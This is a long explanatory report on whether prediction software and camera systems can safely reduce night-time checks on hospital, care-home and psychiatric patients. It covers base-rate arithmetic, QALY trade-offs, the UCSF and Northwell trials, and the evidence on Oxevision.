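A care home might use a program to predict which residents can safely go without checks tonight. Suppose that a harmful event, such as a serious fall, happens on one patient-night in 1,000. The program flags 90% of the nights with an event (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 95% of the uneventful nights as safe (its specificity). Over 100,000 patient-nights, we would expect these results:

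| | Harmful event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Labelled safe | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Under 2% of the alarms come before a real event. In a home with twenty residents, staff would get about one alarm a night, or about 370 a year, and fewer than seven of those would be true. Staff might start to ignore the alarms. But for the resident concerned, a night with an alarm is about 18 times as dangerous as an average night, which is a good reason to look in more often.

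The safe label is wrong far less often, on only about one in 9,500 of the nights it is given to, but this is mostly because events are rare. A program that labelled every night as safe would be right on 999 nights in 1,000. An event is about nine and a half times less likely on a night labelled safe than on an average night. If staff skip the checks on all the nights labelled safe, one event in ten will happen on a night without checks.

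The same program would perform differently where events are more common. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put physiological deterioration in hospital at about one patient-day in 50. At that rate, 27% of the alarms would be true, but one in about 470 safe labels would be wrong. The C-statistic, the usual summary of a score's accuracy, is the chance that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't. It doesn't depend on how rare deterioration is, so a manager deciding whether to skip checks needs to know how often the safe label is wrong on that particular ward.

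Raising the alarm threshold to spare staff can greatly increase the number of missed events. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* compared five such scores. When one alarm in 20 was true, NEWS caught 72% of the events it was supposed to predict. With a threshold high enough to make one alarm in ten true, it caught 41.5%, the best result of the five.

### When to drop a check

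A check is worth dropping if the harm it would be expected to avert is less than the burden of checking. That expected harm is the chance of harm, times the share of it the check would avert, times the size of the loss. The burden includes broken sleep, lost privacy and staff time that could go to someone at higher risk.

On a night that the program has labelled safe, with a 1-in-9,500 chance of an event, someone may still make checks. If every event is fatal unless someone comes in time, and the checks catch a third of them, they save one life every 28,500 such nights. Health economists often measure such gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Briggs and colleagues assume about 6.2 QALYs for each life saved on a ward, or roughly 2,260 days. Spread over 28,500 nights, that is just under two hours of full health per night.

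Under the rule, a resident should be left to sleep if a night of being woken is worse for them than losing two hours of good health. Without the prediction, the chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and the threshold rises to about 18 hours, so most people would keep the checks. After an alarm, the threshold is about 13 days, and the checks should clearly continue.

The two-hour figure for the safe-labelled night is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 11 minutes if only one event in ten would be fatal and we ignore injuries. It rises to nearly three hours if each life saved is worth 9.3 QALYs, and falls to about one hour at 3.1 QALYs. Briggs and colleagues' estimate for a schedule that would check sicker patients far more often, and increase the work by 65%, was also sensitive to the QALYs assumed per life saved. At £20,000 per QALY, the schedule would have to prevent 1.28% of deaths to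 be cost-effective if each life saved brought 6.2 QALYs, but only 0.85% at 9.3. They regarded anything under 1% as potentially achievable, so the schedule looked cost-effective only under the higher assumption.

Some people object to weighing broken sleep against a risk of death at all. On one view, small losses to many people can never add up to a reason for letting someone die, because none of them loses as much as the person who dies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a view like this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thought we should rescue a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, even if the rescue interrupts a football match for any number of viewers. Alastair Norcross had taken the opposite side a year earlier, arguing that we already accept some extra road deaths for the convenience of higher speed limits.

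The objection is weaker when the same people get the sleep and run the risk. For a single resident, 28,500 nights is 78 years. Someone who prefers unbroken sleep to a 1-in-28,500 chance each night of being rescued is accepting the added risk for their own comfort, not anyone else's. The objection is much stronger if the program tends to miss one kind of resident, such as people with unusual symptoms. Those residents would suffer most of the deaths while everyone else slept better, and the average risk would not show this.

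QALYs also create a problem for the oldest residents, who have the fewest years left to lose. The rule gives them the weakest claim to checks even though they may be the most likely to fall. A care home can limit both problems by setting a maximum risk for every resident before it applies the rule. Briggs and colleagues designed some of their schedules this way, with a cap on the risk before the next check. They also scheduled at least two checks a day for every patient, because the clinicians they consulted wanted that minimum however low the risk.

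### Planning when looking has a price

The rule treats each check separately, but a check at midnight makes one at half past twelve less useful. Researchers handle this with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are mathematical models of decisions where the true situation is hidden and changes over time. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible situations, updates them with new information, and picks the action with the best expected results. In the version relevant here, checking is one of the actions and carries a penalty.

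Suppose a resident who is well has a 1% chance of becoming unwell in any hour, and a nurse has just found the resident well. The chance that the resident has become unwell is 1% after one hour, 4.9% after five hours and 5.9% after six. If finding an unwell resident is worth 20 times the burden of a visit, the nurse should go back once the chance passes 5%, which is after six hours. If a bed sensor shows a restless night and the hourly chance is really 2%, the nurse should go back after three hours. This simple version covers only the next visit, while a full POMDP also accounts for how each visit affects later ones.

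Working out a full plan takes a lot of computing power, so researchers look for shortcuts. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023), for example, introduces a quick method for choosing actions and a "measuring value" for deciding whether a check is worth making.

*Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) applies this sort of planning to patients at home, although in its model the program has data on the patient's state of health and chooses how intensively to monitor. Health moves up or down a ladder one step at a time, and the bottom step is a crisis. Intensive monitoring makes an upward step more likely but burdens the patient. If it raises that chance by less than the burden of monitoring divided by the harm of a crisis, ordinary monitoring is always best. Otherwise the best plan is to monitor intensively whenever the patient's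 health is at or below a certain step. (The full formula also gives less weight to burdens and harms further in the future.) Doctors and nurses can understand and question a threshold like this, which is an advantage over a schedule that a program produces without explanation.

Checking on people can also cause harm that appears only later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a health app that encourages physical activity. The app can ask users how committed they feel to being active, but frequent questions may make them lose interest. Their model includes this later loss of interest. Similarly, a model of night checks should include the effect of lost sleep on the following day.

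Gao and colleagues also show why a good record doesn't justify stopping checks permanently. A program learning a fixed fact, such as how well a treatment works on average, needs fewer and fewer measurements. But a person's condition keeps changing in ways nobody can fully predict, so even a program with an excellent model of the person may always need some checks. Their results assume that a measurement reveals the true state, which isn't the case when a nurse wakes a patient before counting breaths.

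### The mistakes that fewer checks hide

All these calculations need an accurate estimate of how often things go wrong, which is harder to get with fewer checks. Suppose the care home now visits only when the program raises an alarm, and 100 events occur over 100,000 nights. If the program catches 90 of them, staff find only those 90, and its detection rate appears to be 100%. The rate would also appear to be 100% if the program caught only 60.

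Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases that defendant. In a care home, staff will still discover deaths and broken bones by morning. But without a check, there will be no record of a resident who falls, gets back into bed and says nothing, or of an hour of low oxygen. If the program learns from its own records, it will treat those nights as evidence that skipping checks was safe.

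Fewer checks can also weaken the predictions. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested four versions of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, with some of the measurements removed. Losing the final 12 hours of data worsened the predictions of all four more than losing the same number of measurements at random. The versions that also used the pattern of measurements were more sensitive to timing. This makes sense, because nurses tend to measure more often when they are worried, and a schedule that cuts measurements may remove that clue.

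The remedy is to check a random sample of the nights labelled safe. If staff check 5% of them, each event they find represents about 20 across all the nights labelled safe. If staff don't choose the nights at random, they have to correct for how they chose them. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a system's own scores decide which cases get an audit, a simple estimate can stay wrong however many audits there are. Weighting each audited case by its chance of selection corrects this. A random night check makes the resident lose some sleep but doesn't put them in more danger, whereas a random test in lending or bail means taking a risk on someone the model has rejected.

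*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. A person reviews every AI decision with a confidence score below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. An error found by a random check raises the threshold sharply, so people review more cases, while an error among the cases already under review lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles close to a limit the user sets. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the reviewer is always right. In tests on screening harmful chatbot answers and on labelling text and images, the share mostly stayed near the limit.

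Random checks are weakest when harmful events are rare. In our example, auditing 5% of the safe-labelled nights would find half an event on average per 100,000 patient-nights, so most audits of that size would find nothing. The margin of error in Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee shrinks as errors accumulate. With 5% random checks, it takes at least 2,000 harmful events, or two million patient-nights, to bring the margin down to one percentage point. A home with twenty residents would need 274 years to collect that much data, but a thousand such homes sharing their data could collect it in about 100 days.

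Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits escaped errors per decision and works better when errors are rare. The limit must be strict, because if an event happens once per 1,000 nights, a care home could meet a limit of one missed event per 1,000 nights without checking anybody. Auditors could instead look for something more common, such as spells of low oxygen, and get an answer much sooner. But fewer such spells may not mean fewer deaths, and Khanna and colleagues' trial left this unclear.

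Small groups are even harder to protect. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers a wrongly rejected group that makes up 1% of rejected cases. If a lender approves 1% of rejected cases at random, it can take 100 rounds on average to observe one case from that group. A care home that suspects its program misses certain residents, such as those who can't call out, should audit those residents more often and adjust the statistical weights to account for the extra audits.

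Tamizholi and colleagues use random changes for a similar purpose. When their program's threshold would put nearly everyone on the same kind of monitoring, it sometimes moves the threshold so that it keeps learning about both kinds. Some of these moves reduce monitoring, but only for patients in fairly good health. The program also starts with cautious assumptions. When these carried the weight of ten observations, the threshold fell below the best level at some point in 82 of 100 simulated runs, leaving some patients with too little monitoring. This never happened when they carried the weight of 1,000 observations, but the program took longer to learn how much monitoring patients needed.

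## What happened when algorithms told hospitals which patients to check less?

Software that looks for hospital patients who are getting worse can also identify those who are probably fine. Medical Xpress' *Vital sign collection based on patient risk for clinical deterioration* (2013) describes an early study of this idea at the University of Chicago. The 54,096 patients had about one adverse event for every 108 days in hospital, and the researchers suggested that nurses might check low-risk patients less often at night. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *New Program to Get a Better Night’s Sleep in the Hospital* describes a pilot at the New York cancer hospital in which staff chose patients to leave undisturbed using a commercial score based on vital signs, nurses' assessments and basic lab results.

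The clearest direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Najafi and colleagues ran in 2019 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

### The San Francisco trial

The UCSF team used past patients' records to build a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs were the patient's age, day of stay, lab results, daytime vital signs and vital signs from earlier nights (Joule, 2023). According to the trial's registration, UCSF's *De-escalating Vital Sign Checks*, the model was meant to predict whether the patient would have abnormal vital signs that night. It did not predict whether the patient would come to harm if no nurse checked.

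When the model estimated at least a 90% chance of a normal night, a notice appeared in the patient's electronic record. The doctor could cancel the night checks, dismiss the notice for an hour or until the next day, or ignore it.

*To Sleep, Perchance to Dream* (Dinerstein, 2022) quotes the researchers as choosing the 90% cut-off because they wanted to spare many patients overnight checks and because 94% of the nights above it turned out normal. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the model correctly identified 84% of normal nights and 70% of abnormal ones. If these figures describe the same cut-off, about 15% of all nights had an abnormal reading, compared with 6% of the nights the model selected. An abnormal reading can be as minor as a slightly fast pulse, so the 6% is not a rate of harm.

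The trial covered 1,930 hospital stays by 1,699 patients on general medical wards. The Hospitalist's *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital* gives these results:

| | With the notice (966 stays) | Usual care (964 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Vital sign checks per night | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Longest time without interruption by staff | 4.95 hours | 4.57 hours |
| Delirium | 108 (11%) | 123 (13%) |
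| Transfers to intensive care | 49 (5%) | 47 (5%) |
| Rapid response calls | 68 (7%) | 55 (6%) |
| Cardiac arrest calls | 2 (0.2%) | 9 (0.9%) |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Night checks fell by 31%, and patients had about 23 more minutes in which they could sleep undisturbed.

The reduction was modest partly because doctors and staff often didn't follow the advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *Spin or Not* (2022) reports that doctors declined to order fewer checks 40% of the time. When they did order fewer, staff still did the usual checks on 35% of the nights, perhaps out of habit, without noticing the order had changed. These figures suggest that only about four in ten of the model's recommendations led to a night without the usual checks.

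### Why delirium did not fall

The trial failed on its main outcome, which was delirium. Delirium is a state of sudden confusion that is common among older hospital patients, and lost sleep is one of its causes.

An extra 23 minutes was probably too little to reduce delirium. Patients still woke for blood tests, room cleaning and noisy neighbours. Delirium also has causes that sleep can't remove, including infections and drug side effects. The patients were 53 years old on average, and The Hospitalist notes that the effect on people over 65, who are more prone to delirium, is unknown. Patient Safety Solutions mentions a more structured sleep programme at another hospital that reduced delirium among cancer and spinal surgery patients.

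The trial doesn't rule out a benefit either. Allowing for chance, its results fit anything from about four fewer cases of delirium per 100 stays to one more.

### What 1,930 hospital stays cannot show

The fall in cardiac arrest calls from nine to two is more likely to be due to chance than to skipping checks. A rise from two to nine would have looked alarming, but it would have been equally weak evidence about the effect of skipping checks.

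The trial suggests that large increases in common problems are unlikely. Its results are consistent with anything from about two fewer to two more intensive care transfers per 100 stays, and two more would be a rise of roughly 40%. Rapid response calls, which bring an emergency team to a patient who is getting worse, could have risen by as many as three or four per 100 stays. Dinerstein overstates the result by writing that no patient in the group with the notice went unexpectedly to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

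The trial was far too small to reliably detect increases in rarer harms. If cardiac arrests normally happen in 0.5% of stays, researchers would need about 4,700 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, nearly five times as many as UCSF had. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.55%, they would need about 330,000 in each group.

Two features of the design make harm harder to see. The comparison includes every patient whose doctor refused the advice or whose nurse checked anyway, which would dilute any harm from skipped checks. Patients also go to intensive care only after somebody notices that they are getting worse, so if fewer checks delayed that, the number of transfers might stay the same while patients arrived sicker. The number of recorded cardiac arrests depends less on how closely staff watch patients, but there were only 11.

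### The Northwell model

While UCSF was testing a simpler model on hospital patients at night, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, were building a neural network from old records. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie* (Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues, 2020) reports that they trained and tested it on about 2.3 million admissions and 26 million vital sign assessments from 14 hospitals.

The network uses the patient's age and the recent sequence of pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature readings. It also uses the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which combines such measurements into a number from 0 to 15. At Northwell, staff must intervene when the score is 7 or more, so the researchers called a night stable if no score between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. reached 7.

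At the least cautious threshold the researchers considered acceptable, nurses could skip the checks on about half of all patient-nights. Out of every 10,000 nights, the model would label about 5,000 as stable and be wrong about two of them, an error rate of about one in 2,500 among patients left to sleep. It would miss 1.3% of the unstable nights.

Different definitions probably explain most of why this looks far better than UCSF's 6%. At UCSF any abnormal vital sign counted against the model, whereas at Northwell a patient could have a fever and a fast pulse and still score below 7. A plain logistic regression did nearly as well on Northwell's data, sparing 7% fewer nights.

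In the main test, the network wrongly labelled 132 nights as stable. In 77% of them the score only just reached 7, and in two it reached 10. On average, these patients' readings had been steady for three days and then worsened abruptly during the night. More computing power would not have helped much, because there was no visible warning in the evening's data. An alarm set at 110 heartbeats a minute would have caught 113 of the 132, so adding a second safeguard during the night could help more than improving the bedtime prediction.

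### Accurate on old records, untested in use

Northwell's error rates come from nights when nurses did their usual checks. Suppose a nurse found a patient feverish at 2 a.m. and started treatment, and the score peaked at 5, when it might have reached 9 by dawn without the visit. That night would count as stable in the records, and the model would learn from it that such patients can be left to sleep.

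The study partly addressed this problem by hiding a night's readings from the model's later predictions whenever the model labelled that night stable, as would happen if nurses had skipped the checks. This shows that the model can work with missing data, but hiding the readings doesn't remove the effects of treatment that patients received. There may also be an error in the other direction, since waking people raises their pulse and blood pressure and could make a stable patient look unwell.

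The team had not examined deaths or intensive care transfers, and no hospital was using the model. Even the "prospective" test used records from May to August 2019, and no nurse or doctor saw the predictions. The test therefore could not show how often staff would refuse or forget the advice, which mattered a great deal in San Francisco.

Tóth and colleagues planned a pilot. Fierce Healthcare reported that nurses would still look in on the less sick patients but would not wake them. Northwell does not appear to have published any results. When its research arm, the Feinstein Institutes, announced new work in November 2025, it said only that the team had developed the sleep tool.

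The new work increases monitoring instead. The team put chest sensors on 888 inpatients and used AI to predict who would get worse. The model predicted more than 83% of unplanned intensive care transfers but only half of rapid response calls. Sensors like these might one day make it safer to skip a check, but Northwell presents them as a way to notice sooner when patients get worse.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

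The closest successor to the San Francisco trial is a randomised pilot of a Stanford system that predicts when a repeat blood count will be stable and prompts the doctor to reconsider ordering it (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025, *SmartAlert*). The pilot covered 9,270 admissions in two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients in the alert group had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after the alert, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the other group. The researchers found no adverse effect on safety.

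That safety evidence is weaker than it appears from the 9,270 admissions, because the alert appears only when a doctor orders repeated tests for a patient with a stable prediction. In roughly the first three months of Stanford's deployment, the software screened more than 9,500 patients but showed the alert for only 146. About 87% of its stable predictions were correct. Errors are easier to accept here because a missed change in a blood count is usually less urgent than a missed fall in blood pressure.

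*Reduced Overnight Vital Signs Improve Sleep in Hospitalized Children*, by Bitterfeld, Fraley and colleagues (May 2026), reported on 109 children at a hospital in Utah. The study used an early warning score with no machine learning, and a doctor and a nurse both had to agree that the child was suitable. Children in one group skipped the midnight and 4 a.m. checks for a single night, and wrist sensors showed that they slept 49 minutes longer. Staff followed the plan much more closely than in San Francisco, and 91% of these children had only one set of measurements overnight.

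No child had an emergency call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. But only 56 children went without the checks, so this result is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The sleep result is also uncertain because the researchers did not assign children at random. They moved 22 children whose doctors had already stopped night checks into the group with fewer checks, and those children may have been healthier or slept better anyway.

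Other work suggests that nurses affect patients' nights more than doctors' orders do. An earlier programme, SIESTA, made it easier for doctors on two hospital units to order quieter nights, and they did so much more often on both. Night-time visits to patients' rooms fell only on the unit that also coached its nurses, by 44%. *A Comparison of Nurse-Driven and Combined Physician and Nurse-Driven Interventions* (2026) finds that a sleep routine led by nurses improved patients' ratings of their sleep, and that changing doctors' orders as well added little or nothing. An accurate model that only sends notices to doctors may therefore change patients' care very little.

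Hospitals have been slow to change. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* (2026) reports that 96% of top-ranked American hospitals acknowledge the importance of sleep, but most lack the staff practices to protect it. According to the review, wearable monitors are also not ready to replace manual checks, because movement disturbs their readings and they produce false alarms. Still, one American group put wireless monitors on patients across eight hospitals, and several of its units now take manual readings every six to eight hours at night instead of every four.

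Most hospital prediction software still directs extra attention to the sickest patients. News 12 (2026) reports on a New Jersey hospital group that recalculates risk scores every 15 minutes and alerts emergency teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate was 23.1% before the group introduced the system and 18.6% afterwards, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. A program that frees nurses from checking low-risk patients is more valuable if they can spend that time on high-risk patients.

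### Births and heart monitors

Much larger trials in obstetrics have compared more monitoring with less. During labour, staff can record the baby's heartbeat continuously with a machine or listen at intervals with a hand-held device. Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* combines 13 trials, most of them from before 1994, with more than 37,000 women in total.

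Continuous recording halved the rate of seizures in newborns but made no clear difference to cerebral palsy or to deaths, which happened in about one birth in 300. Caesarean sections were 63% more common with continuous recording, which also restricted the mother's movement. Much of the harm from monitoring therefore came from how doctors responded to the readings.

The San Francisco trial may have been too small to detect a rare harm like the seizures. They occurred in about one birth in 500, and the finding drew on nine trials with 32,386 births. A trial of 1,930 births, the size of the San Francisco trial, would have seen about four seizures, and listening at intervals could easily have looked just as safe. Even with all the trials combined, the effect on deaths is uncertain, with anything from a 41% reduction to a 23% increase plausible.

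In the largest trial, which dominates the review, every woman had one-to-one care throughout labour, even when staff listened only at intervals. The result therefore can't show what happens when less frequent measurement also means fewer people in the room.

Doctors often leave patients on heart monitors for longer than guidelines recommend, which adds to the alarms that nurses must answer. In an earlier UCSF trial, half of the general medicine teams saw an alert when a patient passed the recommended time. The Hospitalist reports that average monitoring time fell from 50 hours to 41.3, with no significant difference in emergencies. Doctors stopped monitoring after 62% of the alerts, close to the 60% who later accepted the advice on night checks.

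Larger programmes have had similar results. *Assessing Telemetry Utilization in Inpatient Care* (2026) describes a network of 11 New York hospitals where a comparable alert appeared about 52,000 times and led doctors to cancel more than 27,900 monitoring orders. Hours of monitoring per stay fell by 19.5%. Another programme used education, feedback and a financial incentive to cut the use of heart monitors by 69%, without an increase in deaths or emergencies. The alerts applied published rules about who benefits from a heart monitor, so a doctor could see why the software recommended stopping.

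### How far this carries over to psychiatric and home care

Researchers could test these reductions because each one took little protection away from patients. They chose low-risk patients, let a doctor refuse the change, and usually limited it to a night or a particular order. The rest of the ward's care continued, so a patient who skipped the 2 a.m. measurements still had nurses nearby. The Utah study also required a parent or guardian to be present for a child to take part. A small trial with surgical patients kept a sensor under every mattress, including those of the patients whom nurses left to sleep.

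Northwell's remaining safeguard was a plan for nurses to look in on sleeping patients without waking them. On a psychiatric ward, that look is often the check that staff might drop, and RDaSH already requires a similar one every hour as its minimum. The hospital trials therefore do not support removing the hourly look. They are more relevant to psychiatric patients whom staff wake to measure blood pressure when nothing suggests physical illness.

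Choosing low-risk patients is also harder in psychiatry. Nurses measure vital signs several times a day, which gives a model millions of outcomes to learn from, but suicide is rare, and staff's risk ratings have predicted it poorly. A patient thinking about self-harm may also plan around the nurse's checks, which isn't a concern with an infection.

People at home may be alone between visits, and their doctors have less information. The San Francisco doctors had lab results and could go to the patient's bedside before deciding whether to reduce checks, while a doctor responsible for someone at home may not have seen them for weeks. In a hospital, the morning round also ends the night's reduced checks. Reduced monitoring at home needs a similar end point, such as a 9 a.m. phone call that somebody follows up if there is no answer, or it could continue indefinitely.

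Care homes are the most promising place for a trial because they have staff on site all night. Researchers could randomly assign low-risk residents to hourly or three-hourly visits, leave the bed sensors running, and measure sleep and harm. If a harmful event happens on one night in 1,000, as in the invented care home, researchers would need about 23,500 resident-nights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A hundred homes with twenty residents each could provide enough nights for both groups in under a month, but the trial should run longer because repeated nights from the same resident add less information than nights from different people.

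## Can cameras and sensors replace a person looking in?

The hospital trials cut measurements but kept nurses nearby to look in on patients. For about a decade, some psychiatric wards in England have had a camera system, Oxevision, that can do some of this checking. Half of England's mental health trusts have used it, according to a Press Association report in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. A public inquiry has spent much of 2026 examining whether staff used it in place of visits.

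### How Oxevision works

A unit on the bedroom wall holds an infrared-sensitive camera that works in the dark. The software estimates a patient's pulse by tracking tiny changes in the brightness of exposed skin as blood moves through it, and estimates breathing by tracking the movement of the chest. A nurse uses a monitor in the nurses' station or a tablet to request a reading, and can see up to 15 seconds of video while the system takes it.

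The software also tracks where the patient is in the room and how active they are, and alerts staff when these match a pattern they should know about. Staff who respond to an alert on the screen see a short, blurred clip. The system can also produce activity reports, which help doctors judge how well a patient has been sleeping.

Ordinary CCTV lets someone watch the picture continuously. Oxevision's software analyses the picture continuously, but staff see the patient only when they request a reading or respond to an alert. A patient in a room with a working camera may therefore go unseen by anyone for hours. The system senses, does some of the interpreting and raises alerts, but staff have to do everything after that.

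Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), which is investigating deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex. They found that the readings could match ordinary ward measurements if the patient kept still and enough skin was visible. But an accurate pulse reading is of limited use for preventing self-harm, because a patient in great distress may have a normal pulse.

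### Adding a camera or removing a visit

A ward can add remote monitoring to in-person visits or use it to replace them. Replacing them is called substitution, and it can make the same camera far less safe.

In the earlier example, staff check every 15 minutes and the critical window is five minutes, so a check comes in time for one event in three. Suppose the ward adds a camera whose alerts bring somebody in time for half of all events, whether or not a check is due. Together, the checks and alerts bring somebody in time for two-thirds of events. If the ward then stops the checks, the share falls to half, which is still higher than the one-third from checks alone.

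Now suppose the ward is so busy that the alerts bring timely help for only one event in ten. Staff then reach 40% of events in time if they keep the checks, and 10% if they drop them. In this example, replacing the checks with alerts is safer than the old routine only if the alerts bring timely help for more than a third of events, which depends on the staff as much as on the camera. The calculation also leaves out what else happens on a visit, such as a patient mentioning that the evening's phone call went badly.

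*Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review for England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), summarises the maker's own materials. In them, the maker expects patients to sleep better because staff would need to make fewer night-time observations, but it also emphasises that the technology should enhance staff care and not replace it. These two aims are compatible only if opening a sleeping patient's door doesn't count as care. Veale, who thinks most patients should be left to sleep, might accept that. But the check is meant to find the occasional patient who isn't sleeping safely, so dropping it removes some protection.

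An early study by Barrera and colleagues (2020) looked at an acute psychiatric ward where staff used the system to make night observations from the nursing office instead of going to each bedroom. Staff completed the required observations, and there were no significant gaps in their use of the system. Because the study was qualitative, it can show that the routine was workable on one ward, but not whether it was as safe as checking each bedroom in person.

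### What happened to falls, assaults and self-harm

Most of the evidence on safety comes from studies that compare the number of incidents on a ward before and after it installs the system. Three of the best-known come from the same organisation, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust. Donnelly and Christodoulou described them to the Lampard Inquiry.

Ndebele and colleagues (2022) studied a psychiatric intensive care unit for men with cameras in 12 bedrooms. They used data on 31 patients from the year before installation and the year after. Assaults fell, and so did the use of fast-acting sedatives after assaults. Assaults in the bedrooms also fell, but that drop could easily be due to chance. With so few patients, the arrival or departure of one or two violent people could change the result. If the unit installed the cameras after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably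 have been better even without them.

Wright and Singh studied two wards for people with dementia, comparing the 12 months before cameras were installed with the 22 months after. Falls at night became less common, and so did visits to emergency departments. Cameras could plausibly help, since a patient with dementia may get up without calling for anyone. But the study had no comparison wards, and the second period was longer and included some seasons twice.

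In the same study, hours of enhanced one-to-one observation fell by 71% after the system came into use. The trust changed its observation policy during data collection, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the policy from that of the cameras, and they did not analyse the figure further. If falls really dropped while staff spent that much less time beside patients, it would strongly support using cameras for some of the observation.

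In a later study, the one most often cited on self-harm, Ndebele and colleagues (2024) compared one female and one male ward that had Oxevision with similar wards that did not. They reported that self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% relative to the comparison wards. On the Oxevision wards alone, it fell by 22%, but that fall was not statistically significant, and the margin of error included an increase.

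The difference comes from the comparison wards, where self-harm rose. If both groups of wards had started with 100 incidents, the Oxevision wards would have fallen to 78 and the comparison wards would have risen to about 139, based on the two percentages. The headline figure is arithmetically correct, since 78 is 44% less than 139. But it reflects the effect of the cameras only if self-harm on the Oxevision wards would also have risen by about 39% without them.

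In a published response, Chua and colleagues argued that this calculation exaggerates the benefit by comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another. Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed that it could mislead, but Donnelly pointed out that the method itself isn't the problem. If many comparison wards had got steadily worse, a 22% fall elsewhere would be more impressive than it looks. With only a few wards, a handful of new patients might have caused the rise, which nobody has explained.

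About 68% of patients on the female Oxevision ward and 76% on the male ward consented to the system, and the cameras stayed off for those who refused. If the cameras do prevent self-harm, results for the whole ward would understate the benefit to the patients who had them on.

### The retracted study and its successor

Combining results from several hospitals should reduce the influence of any one ward. Kekic and colleagues published a study of this kind in 2023, but the journal later retracted it. Some of the authors worked for the maker, Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. They listed the company under their affiliations but did not declare it in the conflicts of interest section. The journal hid names and affiliations from its reviewers, so they could not have known. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

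The retraction concerned disclosure, so it doesn't show that the numbers were wrong. In 2026 the team published an extended version using incident reports from six NHS mental health trusts. It covered self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation. The team described a "promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents, and called for studies with stronger controls.

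Donnelly and Christodoulou gave the new version little weight too. Most of their concerns about the small before-and-after studies carry over when researchers combine them. The team also assumed that the system had the same underlying effect everywhere and that results differed only by chance. That is a strong assumption, since a dementia ward might use the camera to notice people getting out of bed, while an intensive care unit might use it to check on sedated patients. The team published the results for each trust and ward but did not formally test how much they varied.

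This assumption affects how certain the combined result looks. If the effect varies from trust to trust, results from six trusts are a weaker guide to the next one, and the margin of error should be wider. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), a statement by a campaign group led by people with experience of psychiatric services, links to a critique of a meta-analysis of the system. According to the critique, the analysis found no statistically significant association with four of five measures of safety. If only one of the five is significant, it is weak evidence, because with five independent measures and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 23%.

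### Where the savings come from

The question of substitution is harder to avoid in the four economic studies, all of which had a declared conflict of interest. Their cost estimates depend on assumptions about how the system changes incidents and staff time.

Malcolm and colleagues, working for a consultancy that Oxehealth funded, modelled acute wards for adults and found that the system would probably save money. The saving depended on a 20% reduction in the hours staff spent on one-to-one observation, with a margin of error from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When the researchers left the reduction out, the system no longer saved money.

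Their model of psychiatric intensive care units depended even more on the assumed change in one-to-one observation. It assumed a 7% reduction, but the data were compatible with a 41% increase. The model predicted savings of about £72,000 a year for an average ward, or £1,140 if one-to-one observation stayed the same. More than 98% of the predicted savings therefore came from staff doing less one-to-one observation. At the £30 an hour that the model assumed for night staff, the difference would pay for about six and a half hours of observation every day.

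The study compared ordinary care with ordinary care plus the camera, but any staff hours a ward saves this way come from having someone spend less time at a patient's side. That could be good if the camera gave the team enough confidence to reduce observation of a patient who no longer needed constant company, but it would be bad if a manager had already spent the expected savings and the team felt obliged to cut the hours.

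The other two studies are weaker. The York consultancy's earlier analysis relied on calculations by Oxehealth and gave no margins of error, and its researchers had not seen the underlying data. Buckley and colleagues had not seen the underlying data for their study either, and the journal retracted it on 15 July 2026 with their agreement. The editors also found that the study had not adequately justified some of its assumptions or dealt with the risk of bias. According to a note in the paper, the maker took part in the decision to publish.

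None of these models included the harm to patients from seeing staff less often, or the benefit of an unbroken night's sleep. Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that fewer one-to-one observations could help some patients but leave others feeling that nobody was looking after them. Economists can't include these effects until clinical researchers have measured them.

### What independent reviewers concluded

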